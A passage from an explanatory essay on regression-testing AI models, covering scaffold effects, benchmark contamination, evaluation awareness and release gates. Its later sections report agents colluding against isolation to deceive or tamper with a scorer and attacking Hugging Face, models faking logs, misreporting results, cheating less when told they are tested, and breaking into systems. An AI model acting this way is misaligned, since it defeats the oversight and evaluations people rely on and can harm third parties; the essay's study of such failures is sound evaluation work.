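| New scaffold | 52% | 66% | 14 |
| Difference | 12 | 21 | |

The old model in the old scaffold scored 40%, and the new model in the new scaffold scores 66%, a rise of 26 points. With the notation from the first section, where S(H, M) is the score of model M and H now stands for the scaffold alone, the rise splits into three parts:

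- the model's effect in the old scaffold, S(H₀, M₁) − S(H₀, M₀) = 45 − 40 = 5
- the scaffold's effect on the old model, S(H₁, M₀) − S(H₀, M₀) = 52 − 40 = 12
- the interaction, S(H₁, M₁) − S(H₁, M₀) − S(H₀, M₁) + S(H₀, M₀) = 66 − 52 − 45 + 40 = 9

The interaction is the part of the rise that appears only when the new model and the new scaffold are used together. Perhaps the new scaffold lets an agent keep notes, and only the new model is good at using them.

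A model regression test with the old scaffold gives 5 points. Backfilling, here by running the old model in the new scaffold, gives 14 because it attributes the whole interaction to the model. Both figures are correct. In the MLE-bench example, the two methods differed by less than half a point, so the choice between them mostly depended on cost. Here the choice determines whether the new model looks slightly or much better at hacking.

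Something more extreme happened on CORE-Bench Hard, the test of reproducing scientific papers. Its leaderboard has results for two Claude models in two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and Claude Code. These are the scores on *CORE-Bench Hard* before anyone corrected the grading errors:

| | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% | 35.6 |

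With CORE-Agent frozen, the newer model appears worse than the older one, scoring 8.9 points lower. Upgrading only the scaffold also lowers the score by 8.9 points, but upgrading both raises it by 26.7, an interaction of about 44 points. Each combination was run once on 45 tasks. Each drop is only four tasks and could easily be chance, but adding the second upgrade to either one raises the score from 42.2% to 77.8%, a difference of 16 tasks.

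The leaderboard's team had expected models and scaffolds to be loosely coupled, so that one scaffold could work for all models. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, their December 2025 post, offers two explanations for why Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, its own product, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

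The same calculation works for a larger table. Yao and colleagues predict each score by adding the model's average to the scaffold's and subtracting the overall average. They count the difference between the actual and predicted scores as interaction. Kimi-K3 in Claude Code scored about 7 points lower than predicted, and Qwen in Goose about 24 points lower.

Interactions are hard to measure precisely because each one combines the noise in four scores. If the invented company ran every combination once on 500 tasks, the standard error of the interaction would be about 4.4 points, assuming the four scores are independent, so the 9-point interaction would be only just distinguishable from zero. Comparing results task by task would help, as it does when comparing two models.

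### Should everyone use the same scaffold?

People who favor a common scaffold want to compare models, which they can't do if everything else changes too. Before the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, only two of its nine benchmarks had results from a single scaffold for four or more of the models Kapoor and colleagues wanted to compare. Epoch AI considers a standardized scaffold usually good enough for comparing models, and notes that customizing the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the test.

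Some evidence suggests that models score almost as well with a good common scaffold as with one chosen for each model. Yao and colleagues used some of their tasks to choose the best scaffold for each model, then tested those choices on the remaining tasks. Compared with using a single scaffold for every model, this changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points either way, but raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points. Most of the apparent advantage of choosing a scaffold for each model disappeared on new tasks. However, they chose among seven existing products, and engineers who built a scaffold for one model might gain more.

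The case against a common scaffold is strongest for dangerous capabilities. A criminal who wants an agent to break into a server will use whatever scaffold works best, whether or not last year's model was tested with it. In the invented example, a model that can solve 66% of the tasks scores 45% with the frozen scaffold. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It thinks that assessing the limits of what AI can do requires using leading products such as Claude Code.

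A common scaffold also biases results, because its developers designed it for particular models, usually older ones. As models change, it may suit them less and less, and its scores will then increasingly understate progress. It may also stop working. Kapoor and colleagues had to repair several scaffolds after OpenAI removed a setting from its interface for the o3 and o4-mini models.

But a tailored scaffold can raise a score for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, studied software that automatically searches for better prompts and settings. On a set of questions about aging and longevity, Qwen3-14B scored 20.3% with its reasoning switched off. Two automatically tailored setups scored 54.0% and 54.5%, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 53.9%. On one group of questions, the tailored setups answered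 "Yes" at least 94% of the time, compared with 16% for the original setup.

In another of their cases, the starting setup had given the model so few tokens that the scorer couldn't find an answer in any of 556 replies. The search found a way to recover some answers, but switching off the model's reasoning worked about as well and used less than half the tokens. This sort of gain is real, in that the model could answer the questions all along, but it mainly shows that the starting setup was bad. A team that compared the model in that setup with a carefully tuned newer model would greatly exaggerate the progress between the two.

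Tailoring a scaffold to a benchmark can also give the model some of the answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold in the official repository of one customer-service benchmark included some of the benchmark's tasks as worked examples. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, when they used an AI model to search the logs.

Much of this dispute is about which mistake would be worse. Someone choosing between two models for a product loses little if both scores are a few points too low, as long as the comparison is fair. But when evaluators are deciding whether a model could help with a cyberattack, a score that is too low may hide a serious risk, so it makes sense to tolerate some exaggeration there, provided they check that the tailored agent really did the tasks.

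### Two runs and a stated budget

One compromise is to report both. The evaluator runs each new model once in the frozen scaffold and once in the best scaffold it can build, and states how much effort went into the second (the elicitation budget). In the invented example, the evaluator would report 45% and 66% for the new model. The tools already exist. Inspect Evals' *Configurability Standard for inspect_evals tasks* requires each task to run with sensible defaults from a single command and to let users substitute their own agent without editing the task's code.

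A useful statement of the budget needs more than a sum of money. It should cover at least:

- how many days engineers spent on the scaffold, and what tools they had
- how many versions they tried, and on which tasks
- the tokens, time, memory and number of attempts that the agent had for each task
- whether they had special access, such as a version of the model that refuses less

The number of versions tried matters because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose engineers run 20 equally good scaffolds once each. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the best score will on average be about 2.8 points too high. The exaggeration could be much larger if the engineers also adjust the scaffolds after seeing which tasks fail. Xu and Chen cite a study by Ding and colleagues that attributed an average of 54% of the gains from such searches to overfitting, meaning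 that those gains did not carry over to new tasks. Engineers can avoid this problem by developing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

The evaluation budget should also include simple alternatives, because more effort does not always help. When Kapoor and colleagues gave models more room to reason, accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons, so a best-effort run that always used the highest setting would not have produced the best results.

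Without the old model's 52% in the new scaffold, a reader of the two runs can't tell that the old model would also have gained 12 of the 21 points between 45% and 66%. Evaluators should therefore run the previous model in the new scaffold whenever it is still available. This third run needs no new engineering, but the computing time can be expensive on some benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues paid an average of $13 per run on their cheapest benchmark and over $450 on their most expensive, where they skipped Claude Opus 4.1 because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

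Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal effort. Ten days of engineering this year may achieve more than ten days did last year, because the engineers have learned from the earlier scaffold and have better tools. A rise in best-effort scores therefore partly reflects the engineers' greater skill at elicitation. That is acceptable when judging what a model could be used to do, since attackers learn too. But the score is only a lower bound, because someone with a larger budget might get more out of the same model.

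The frozen run needs maintenance as well. If a new model can't use one of its tools, as Qwen couldn't in Goose, the score will be a poor measure of what has changed in the model. A team can check for this by counting invalid tool calls and unreadable answers in each run. When these counts jump for a new model, it is probably time to adopt a new frozen scaffold and run the last few models in both the old and new ones, so that the two series of scores can be compared.

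## When the model knows, has learned or exploits the test

Premise 4 of the argument for transfer is that the item under test does not respond to the test itself. It holds for a climate model. It also holds for harness regression tests on stored transcripts, because old replies don't change however often a team reuses them. In a model regression test, however, it can fail in three ways:

| Failure | What the heat-flow program would have to do | What breaks in the regression test |
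|---|---|---|
| Contamination: the model's training data included test material | Return 37.5, 6.25 and 0 from memory and fail on any other wall | The comparison with the earlier score, because the new model may have seen answers that the old one hadn't |
| Evaluation awareness: the model recognizes a test and behaves differently | Solve the equation properly for the CI service and carelessly for everyone else | The step from the test result to behavior in real use |
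| Score exploitation: the model earns the score without doing the task | Replace the stored temperatures with its own output | The scorer, because a pass no longer shows that the model did the task |

All three can leave a score perfectly repeatable.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs that Bjarnason and colleagues used to measure noise, takes its tasks from resolved bug reports in open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair. Hidden tests check whether its fix works, and regression tests check that it broke nothing else. The reports, repairs and tests are all public, so they can easily end up in training data.

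OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the tests called a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail.

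OpenAI also tested for contamination by having GPT-5 prompt three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task over 15 turns to try to elicit memorized content. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's ID. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, a second judge model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but no rate, so it is unclear how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized.

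The two problems make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original repair can pass a test that a competent programmer who hasn't seen it would fail. One task required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. A gain of that size is therefore no longer good evidence of better programming, although memorization may not explain this rise, since older models may have solved some of the same tasks.

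The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. According to the software vendor Morph, leading models were scoring between 80% and 95% by September 2026. Some of the flawed tasks are very difficult rather than impossible, so a score above 83.6% doesn't prove that a model has memorized answers, but it is a reason to suspect so.

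Careful versioning didn't prevent this. Eleven days before OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI had upgraded the scaffold, environment and token limits in its own version of the benchmark, raised the version number to 2.0.0 and re-run the key models. By September, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* carried the label "Flawed". Version numbers record changes to the task, so they don't reveal contamination, which changes what a score means even when the task stays the same.

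### One sentence about a benchmark

Recognizing a test does harm only if the model also acts on it, so evaluators need to measure both. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured recognition in *EvalDetectBench* by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asking in several ways whether each was a test. Their main measure is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

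These figures are probably an upper limit on what the models would notice without being asked, provided the models answered honestly. The figures don't show how the models would behave.

A small experiment from November 2026 measured behavior. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a coding task with a tempting shortcut. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." These are the shares of attempts in which the model took the shortcut:

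| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 57% | 34% | −23 |
| With the sentence | 53% | 7% | −46 |

A model regression test with the sentence would show twice as large an improvement as one without it. The sentence hardly affected the old model, Fable 5.1, so a developer who had checked it there could reasonably have judged it harmless and left it in the prompt. Even the 34% may be too low an estimate for real use, because Fable 5.2 may sometimes have recognized the test without being told.

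This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The sentence also had the largest effect of several changes tested in an earlier experiment, so its effect may be smaller elsewhere. But another result suggests the same thing. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the environments that peralice's group had built to elicit cheating, yet it did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task with a scoring flaw.

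Anthropic has used tools that interpret its models' internal activity to look for awareness of being tested. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the report published with the model) states that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. However, cheema points out that the card gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

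A model that believes it is being tested may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. The second reason may explain why Claude models broke into real systems during Anthropic's security exercises.

Kaplan, however, cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behavior. This is compatible with peralice's result if the effect of awareness depends on the model, as the small change in Fable 5.1 suggests. Kaplan also cites a finding that recognizing a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A new version of a model could therefore gain one without the others, which could make an existing evaluation inadequate.

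Sometimes a regression test yields no result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

A developer can try to control for a model's awareness of being tested by suppressing the internal signs of that awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. An ordinary test could therefore have understated how much the model would cooperate with misuse in real use. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely have, and the altered model differs slightly from the one customers will use.

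A simpler check, which anyone can run, is to repeat a test with and without a sentence about testing in the prompt. This doubles the number of runs and can't show how the model would behave if it had no suspicion that it was being tested. But if the results differ greatly, part of any change between versions may be a change in how the model treats tests.

### Agents that studied the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Some of the tasks were, by mistake, impossible to solve in the intended way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what followed. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of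 AI.

The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task without solving it. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of them worked together on ways to deceive or tamper with the scoring. About 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

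As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented the check that the agents anticipated, so the original cheat would have passed. A regression test that compared only scores would therefore have ranked a model that cheated on an impossible task above a predecessor that failed without cheating.

The cooperation also undermines the statistics, because one agent's discovery could change hundreds of results that the standard-error formulas treat as independent.

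The investigators couldn't rerun the experiment with the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and locked away after the incident.

This was an extreme case, and the 1,200 agents were a small fraction of those that OpenAI launched. Milder cases seem common. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. Removing impossible tasks before an evaluation makes sense, because agents can pass them only by cheating.

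A model can also pass a test without cheating and still not do the job the score is supposed to represent. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed AI-written fixes drawn from a pool of 95 issues. They would have rejected many fixes that passed the tests.

### Stable tests wear out

A simulation team can leave its tests on a public website for 20 years without the heat-flow program getting any better at matching the stored temperatures. This stability makes regression tests useful. A public AI test becomes less informative over time because each new model may have trained on more copies of the questions and more discussion of the answers. Training may also teach a model to recognize the test or exploit its scorer.

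Scores on an unchanged test can be compared from year to year, but they become less meaningful over time. An evaluator can get fresh results by replacing the test, but then has no earlier scores to compare them with. Several methods compromise between keeping and replacing the test, but each gives up some comparability.

OpenAI recommends privately written tests. Its example is GDPval, for which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. OpenAI admits that this takes a lot of resources. Private tests also give their owner control of the comparison, because outsiders can't repeat a run, check a grading dispute or add results for an older model unless the owner agrees. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the owner has to send the tasks there, so they may not stay private.

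SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, has both public and private tasks. Morph reports that the top model in September 2026 scored 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the private one. Contamination could explain the gap, but so could harder private tasks. Testing a model trained before the public tasks appeared would help distinguish these explanations, because that model could not have learned the tasks in training.

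Keeping a test secret doesn't make it correct, either. OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in its predecessor, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Outsiders can do such an audit themselves unless the tasks are private, in which case only the owner can arrange one.

**Rotation with an anchor set.** Suppose a private test has 400 questions, and the team replaces 300 of them every year. The other 100, called anchors, stay the same so that the team can compare scores across years. Last year's model got 60% on each part. This year's model gets 66% on the anchors and 70% on the new questions. If the anchors are still secret, the model has improved by about 6 points, and the new questions are about 4 points easier than the ones they replaced.

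But the anchors are the oldest questions in the test and have had the most opportunities to leak. If the new model has merely learned the answers to six of them, it hasn't improved, and the new questions are 10 points easier. Its scores would be the same as if it had improved. Running last year's model on the new questions would distinguish the two cases, because that model should score about 64% if the new model has improved and 70% if it has only learned the answers. Rotation therefore reduces the need for a backfill but doesn't eliminate it.

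A small anchor set is also imprecise. If the two models differ on 20 of the 100 anchors, the standard error of the 6-point gain is about 4.4 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. A larger set would be more precise, but it would leave more of the test exposed from year to year.

**New variants.** A program can create variants of a test by changing the names and numbers in a task, or by renaming the functions in a piece of code so that a memorized repair no longer fits. If a model does much better on the originals than on equally difficult variants, it has probably learned the originals. But it is hard to show that the variants are equally difficult. If each model gets its own variants, the team also can't compare results question by question. It can do so if it gives both models the same new batch, which requires that the older model still be available.

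Variants help much less with evaluation awareness. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), describes tests that give a model the opportunity to commit blackmail and other crimes. The tests were many similar versions of three basic scenarios, and the model showed clear signs of recognizing all three. Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real behavior and withheld the full figures. Earlier system cards had included results from a version of this suite, so readers could no longer use it to compare the new model with its predecessors.

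Real conversations are a more natural source of variants. A team can remove the last reply from one and have the new model write its own. However, Li and colleagues found that which model had written the rest of the conversation still affected how test-like the conversation seemed, even after they had replaced nine messages. They therefore recommend using conversations from models in the same family as the model under test. Switching to another source of conversations could change a regression test's result even if the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

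**Transcript review.** Reading what a model did can expose all three failures without changing the test. Endor Labs reports in *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* that it removed 63 solutions from a November 2026 coding test of Claude Fable 5.2 because the model had recalled the original repair. If reviewers remove different tasks for two models, however, the models' scores are based on different sets of tasks. A fair comparison should use only the tasks that remain for both models and state how many there are.

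The review also has to be thorough. When peralice skimmed the few attempts the grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations sounded honest, so peralice at first thought the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

This can become expensive. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 in API credits on the ExploitGym investigation, or about $300 per transcript, although part of this went to analyzing messages and running experiments. They had to depend on AI reviewers that were often unreliable. Readers of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, drew attention to a footnote about an agent that had submitted a malicious change to someone else's code with a misleading description. The AI reviewer's account did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second AI reviewer suggested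 that the first had overstated the problem. The investigators saw no evidence that either reviewer had downplayed it on purpose.

The transcripts were not entirely reliable. In about 7% of them, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) describes these as small tests that were easy to notice, and says the investigators did not see agents successfully edit the original source of the transcripts. A harness should keep its logs where the agent can't write to them, because reviewers need an accurate record.

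The reviewer, whether a person or an AI model, becomes part of the scoring and needs its own version label. A team that starts looking for memorized answers this year should apply the same rules to last year's transcripts before comparing scores.

### Ordinary software can be tuned too

One could reply that developers have always tuned software to its tests. The heat-flow developer could have made her program print the three stored temperatures. A compiler's developers can add a shortcut that speeds up one well-known benchmark and little else. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

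So premise 4 is not guaranteed for ordinary software either, and some of the remedies are not specific to AI. Regulators can test a car on the road, and a simulation team can try its program on a wall the developer hasn't seen, for much the same reason that an evaluator writes private questions.

But somebody had to write Volkswagen's software, and an investigator who had the code could look for it there. GPT-5.2 learned a detail of Django's history without anyone programming it to. Its developers may not know which other answers it has learned, and they can't find and delete a line of code to remove them. A model's tendency to recognize tests can also change between versions without anyone intending it. OpenAI's agents searched for new ways to pass while the test was running, which the heat-flow program doesn't do, however badly someone has tuned it.

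The difference is smaller when an AI agent writes the ordinary software. In the benchmark task where peralice saw Fable 5.2 cheat, the model had to speed up part of a Python library and meet a target that peralice had deliberately made harder to reach. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the timed function and tailored its improvements to the test cases. A simulation team that asks an agent to speed up its heat solver should therefore hide some of the test cases from the agent.

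## What a failed test should mean for releasing a model

When the heat-flow developer's temperatures didn't match the reference, the failed test blocked her merge. That rule was easy to follow, because the old code still worked and she could fix one loop the same day. A company that has spent months training a model can't fix a failed test by editing a line, so it has to choose between retraining the model, adding safeguards, limiting access, holding the model back or releasing it anyway. The new model is also meant to differ from the old one, so a rule that blocked every difference would block every release. Anyone who writes a release gate, a rule that blocks a release until the model passes stated tests, therefore has to decide which differences matter.

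### Consistency, non-inferiority and threshold tests

| Test | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether anything has changed | A new version of a scorer gives stored replies the same marks as the old version |
| Non-inferiority | Whether safety has worsened by more than a chosen margin | A new model refuses harmful requests nearly as often as its predecessor |
| Threshold | Whether a dangerous capability has reached a stated level | A model can break into well-protected systems without help |

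The same result can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the earlier example with 500 harmful requests, the share the model failed to refuse rose from 4.0% to 6.4%. The rise was statistically significant, so the new model fails a consistency test. A non-inferiority test depends only on whether the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the increase, about 4.1 points here, is below the margin the team chose. The model passes with a margin of 5 points and fails with a margin of 3.

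Suppose a company sets a threshold of 60% on a set of 200 hacking tasks. The old model solved 116 of them (58%) and the new one solves 124 (62%). If the two models got different results on 40 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points. The 4-point rise could easily be chance, so the new model passes a test of consistency with the old one, but its score is over the threshold. A cautious company would assume that a model has reached the threshold unless the upper confidence limit on its score is below 60%. The old model had already failed by that rule, because its upper limit was about 64%.

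The choice of scaffold can also decide the result. A threshold test should use the score from the best scaffold available. In the earlier example of a frozen and a new scaffold, that score was 66% rather than 45%.

Non-inferiority tests can let small regressions add up when each model is compared only with the one before it. Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points and each new model fails 1.5 points more often than the last. With enough prompts, every model passes, but after six releases the failure rate has risen from 4% to 13%. Statisticians who work on drug trials, where such tests are common, call this biocreep. A team can guard against it by also comparing each candidate with a fixed reference, such as the safest model it has released.

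In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI concluded after more evaluations that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It had said earlier that Astra might. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

This result did not automatically block a release. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deploying a model with a "High" capability, and also during development if the capability is "Critical". An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. People therefore decide what happens after a failed threshold test, and some of them may badly want to release the model.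 That is a good reason to write down the threshold and the consequences of crossing it before anyone sees the score.

### Scores that should rise

Anthropic's January 2026 guide to evaluating agents distinguishes capability evaluations from regression evaluations. A capability evaluation should start with a low pass rate, so that the team has something to work toward. A regression evaluation covers what the agent can already do, so its pass rate should be near 100%, and a decline suggests that something has broken. When an agent passes nearly everything in a capability set, the set can become a regression suite.

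Consistency is the wrong goal for a capability evaluation. If a model's programming score rose from 60% to 75%, a consistency test would fail even though the model had improved. Developers would have to replace the reference result with every release, and a failure would show only that the model had changed. An unexpected fall is still worth investigating, because the cause may be a broken tool or a model that is deliberately underperforming.

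A test that an agent nearly always passes is still useful to a product team that wants to confirm every night that the agent can book a flight. Such a test is of little use for measuring how dangerous a model is, because it can't show further progress. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to find a quick upper bound on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5 before its release. It used 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before. METR could not set an upper bound with these tasks and said it would need more hard ones. It judged that the model was probably still unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on trends and on information from Anthropic.

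Consistency is a sensible goal for changes to the harness and for safeguards that already work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the risk assessment Anthropic published that month, describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. After disclosing it, the company took a less favorable view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A nightly test that sent a known dangerous request to the model by every listed route might have found such a gap within a day, provided the list included the affected route.

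The suite also needs harmless requests, because a safeguard that blocked everything would pass a test made up only of dangerous ones. Similarly, Anthropic had to test Claude's web search on both questions it should look up and questions it should answer from memory, since testing only the first kind could have produced a model that searched for almost everything.

Even an established safeguard may not give the same result every time if it depends on a live model. Suppose a suite has 50 tasks and the model passes each one 99% of the time. The chance that it passes all 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so a rule that blocked release after any failure would stop an unchanged model on about four nights in ten. It makes more sense to set a minimum pass rate and have someone look at each failure. An Anthropic training course recommends something similar for the instructions and add-ons that steer a coding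 agent. If a change lowers the pass rate, someone has to review it before it merges.

### A testing schedule by cost

A team can run cheap tests constantly and save the expensive ones for decisions that justify them:

| When | What to run | Known costs | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every code change | The scorer on stored transcripts, and the harness with a mock model | Seconds, with no model fees | The merge waits |
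| Every night | A few hundred live prompts, including tests of safeguards | About $100, at the cap Inspect Evals once set for sample runs | Someone investigates |
| For each candidate model | Full agent evaluations, with the previous model as a comparison | $13 to over $450 per run on Kapoor and colleagues' benchmarks; one to two weeks per model at METR | The release waits for a review |
| Before major decisions | New tasks and attacks by outside experts | Weeks of expert time | The decision-makers respond in writing |

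The live tests cost $100 a night, or $36,500 a year. They can catch a safeguard that someone has switched off, but a few hundred prompts are too few to reliably detect a rise in the failure rate from 4% to 6%.

Testing a candidate model on the most expensive of Kapoor and colleagues' benchmarks would take nine runs, three for each of the three combinations of model and scaffold recommended earlier, and would cost about $4,000. That is a small sum for a large AI company but not for a university group, and staff time may limit testing more than money does. Controls on development can cost far more. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing for OpenAI's safety controls at 20% during development, although that computing isn't for testing.

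A company should run the full evaluations before its own staff start using the model. Even that may be too late for some risks, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

Each incident should also add a test to the tiers that take fewer resources to run. In Anthropic's course, the team responsible for an incident writes the new test, which then stays in the suite. In one example, an insurer whose website shows customers the status of their claims has a test that checks the logs for personal information.

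Expert testing can't be a fixed suite, because its purpose is to find what the suite misses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly separates static evaluations for known risks from adversarial auditing, which stress-tests the model's alignment. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises.

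### What rules and guidance require

Current rules cover how to run a test in more detail than what should follow from a failure. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result comes from the model and not from a fault in the test, and external validity means it also holds outside the test. These three requirements don't include comparability between versions, so a developer could presumably meet them with a new, repeatable test for each model and never learn whether the latest model was safer than the last.

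Under the network's own guidance, evaluators who refine a test as they go should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This record would help anyone repeat the test later. But the guidance doesn't cover adversarial tests of safeguards, agent evaluations or expert assessments, which make up most of the two expensive tiers. It also leaves open whether it is good practice to use versions of an evaluation that need less computing, as small nightly runs do.

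NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks is voluntary. Its three parts cover choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, and NIST acknowledges that such tests can't meet every evaluation objective. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has also started a program that tests models on data they haven't seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text. Using unseen data should reduce contamination.

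OpenAI's own rules come closer to a release gate. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, its strongest models continually test their own containment, which is much like CI and goes further than a single network check before a run.

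A review still depends on judging evidence, and OpenAI acknowledges that the evidence has to improve a lot. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

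### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Suppose a company follows the whole schedule and its new model passes every test. How reassuring that is depends on how likely a dangerous model would have been to pass. If p is the probability beforehand that the model is dangerous, q is the chance that a dangerous model passes, and s is the chance that a safe one does, then

P(dangerous, given a pass) = pq / (pq + (1 − p)s)

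Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing (p = 10%), and a safe model passes the tests 99% of the time (s = 99%). If a dangerous model passes only 10% of the time (q = 10%), a pass lowers the probability of danger from 10% to about 1%. If q = 90%, perhaps because a dangerous model usually recognizes a test and behaves well, a pass lowers it only to about 9%. Repeating the tests won't help much if the same model recognizes them every time.

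Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Besides test scores, it relied on the claim that Anthropic's models were unlikely to be very good at getting around its oversight unnoticed. It also cited the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to cause misalignment, and monitoring that would probably catch harmful actions.

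The argument from earlier models resembles a regression test in which those models are the reference result. If Anthropic's tests missed something in the earlier models, they could miss it again in the new ones.

In October, METR published an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In the formula's terms, they doubted that q was small.

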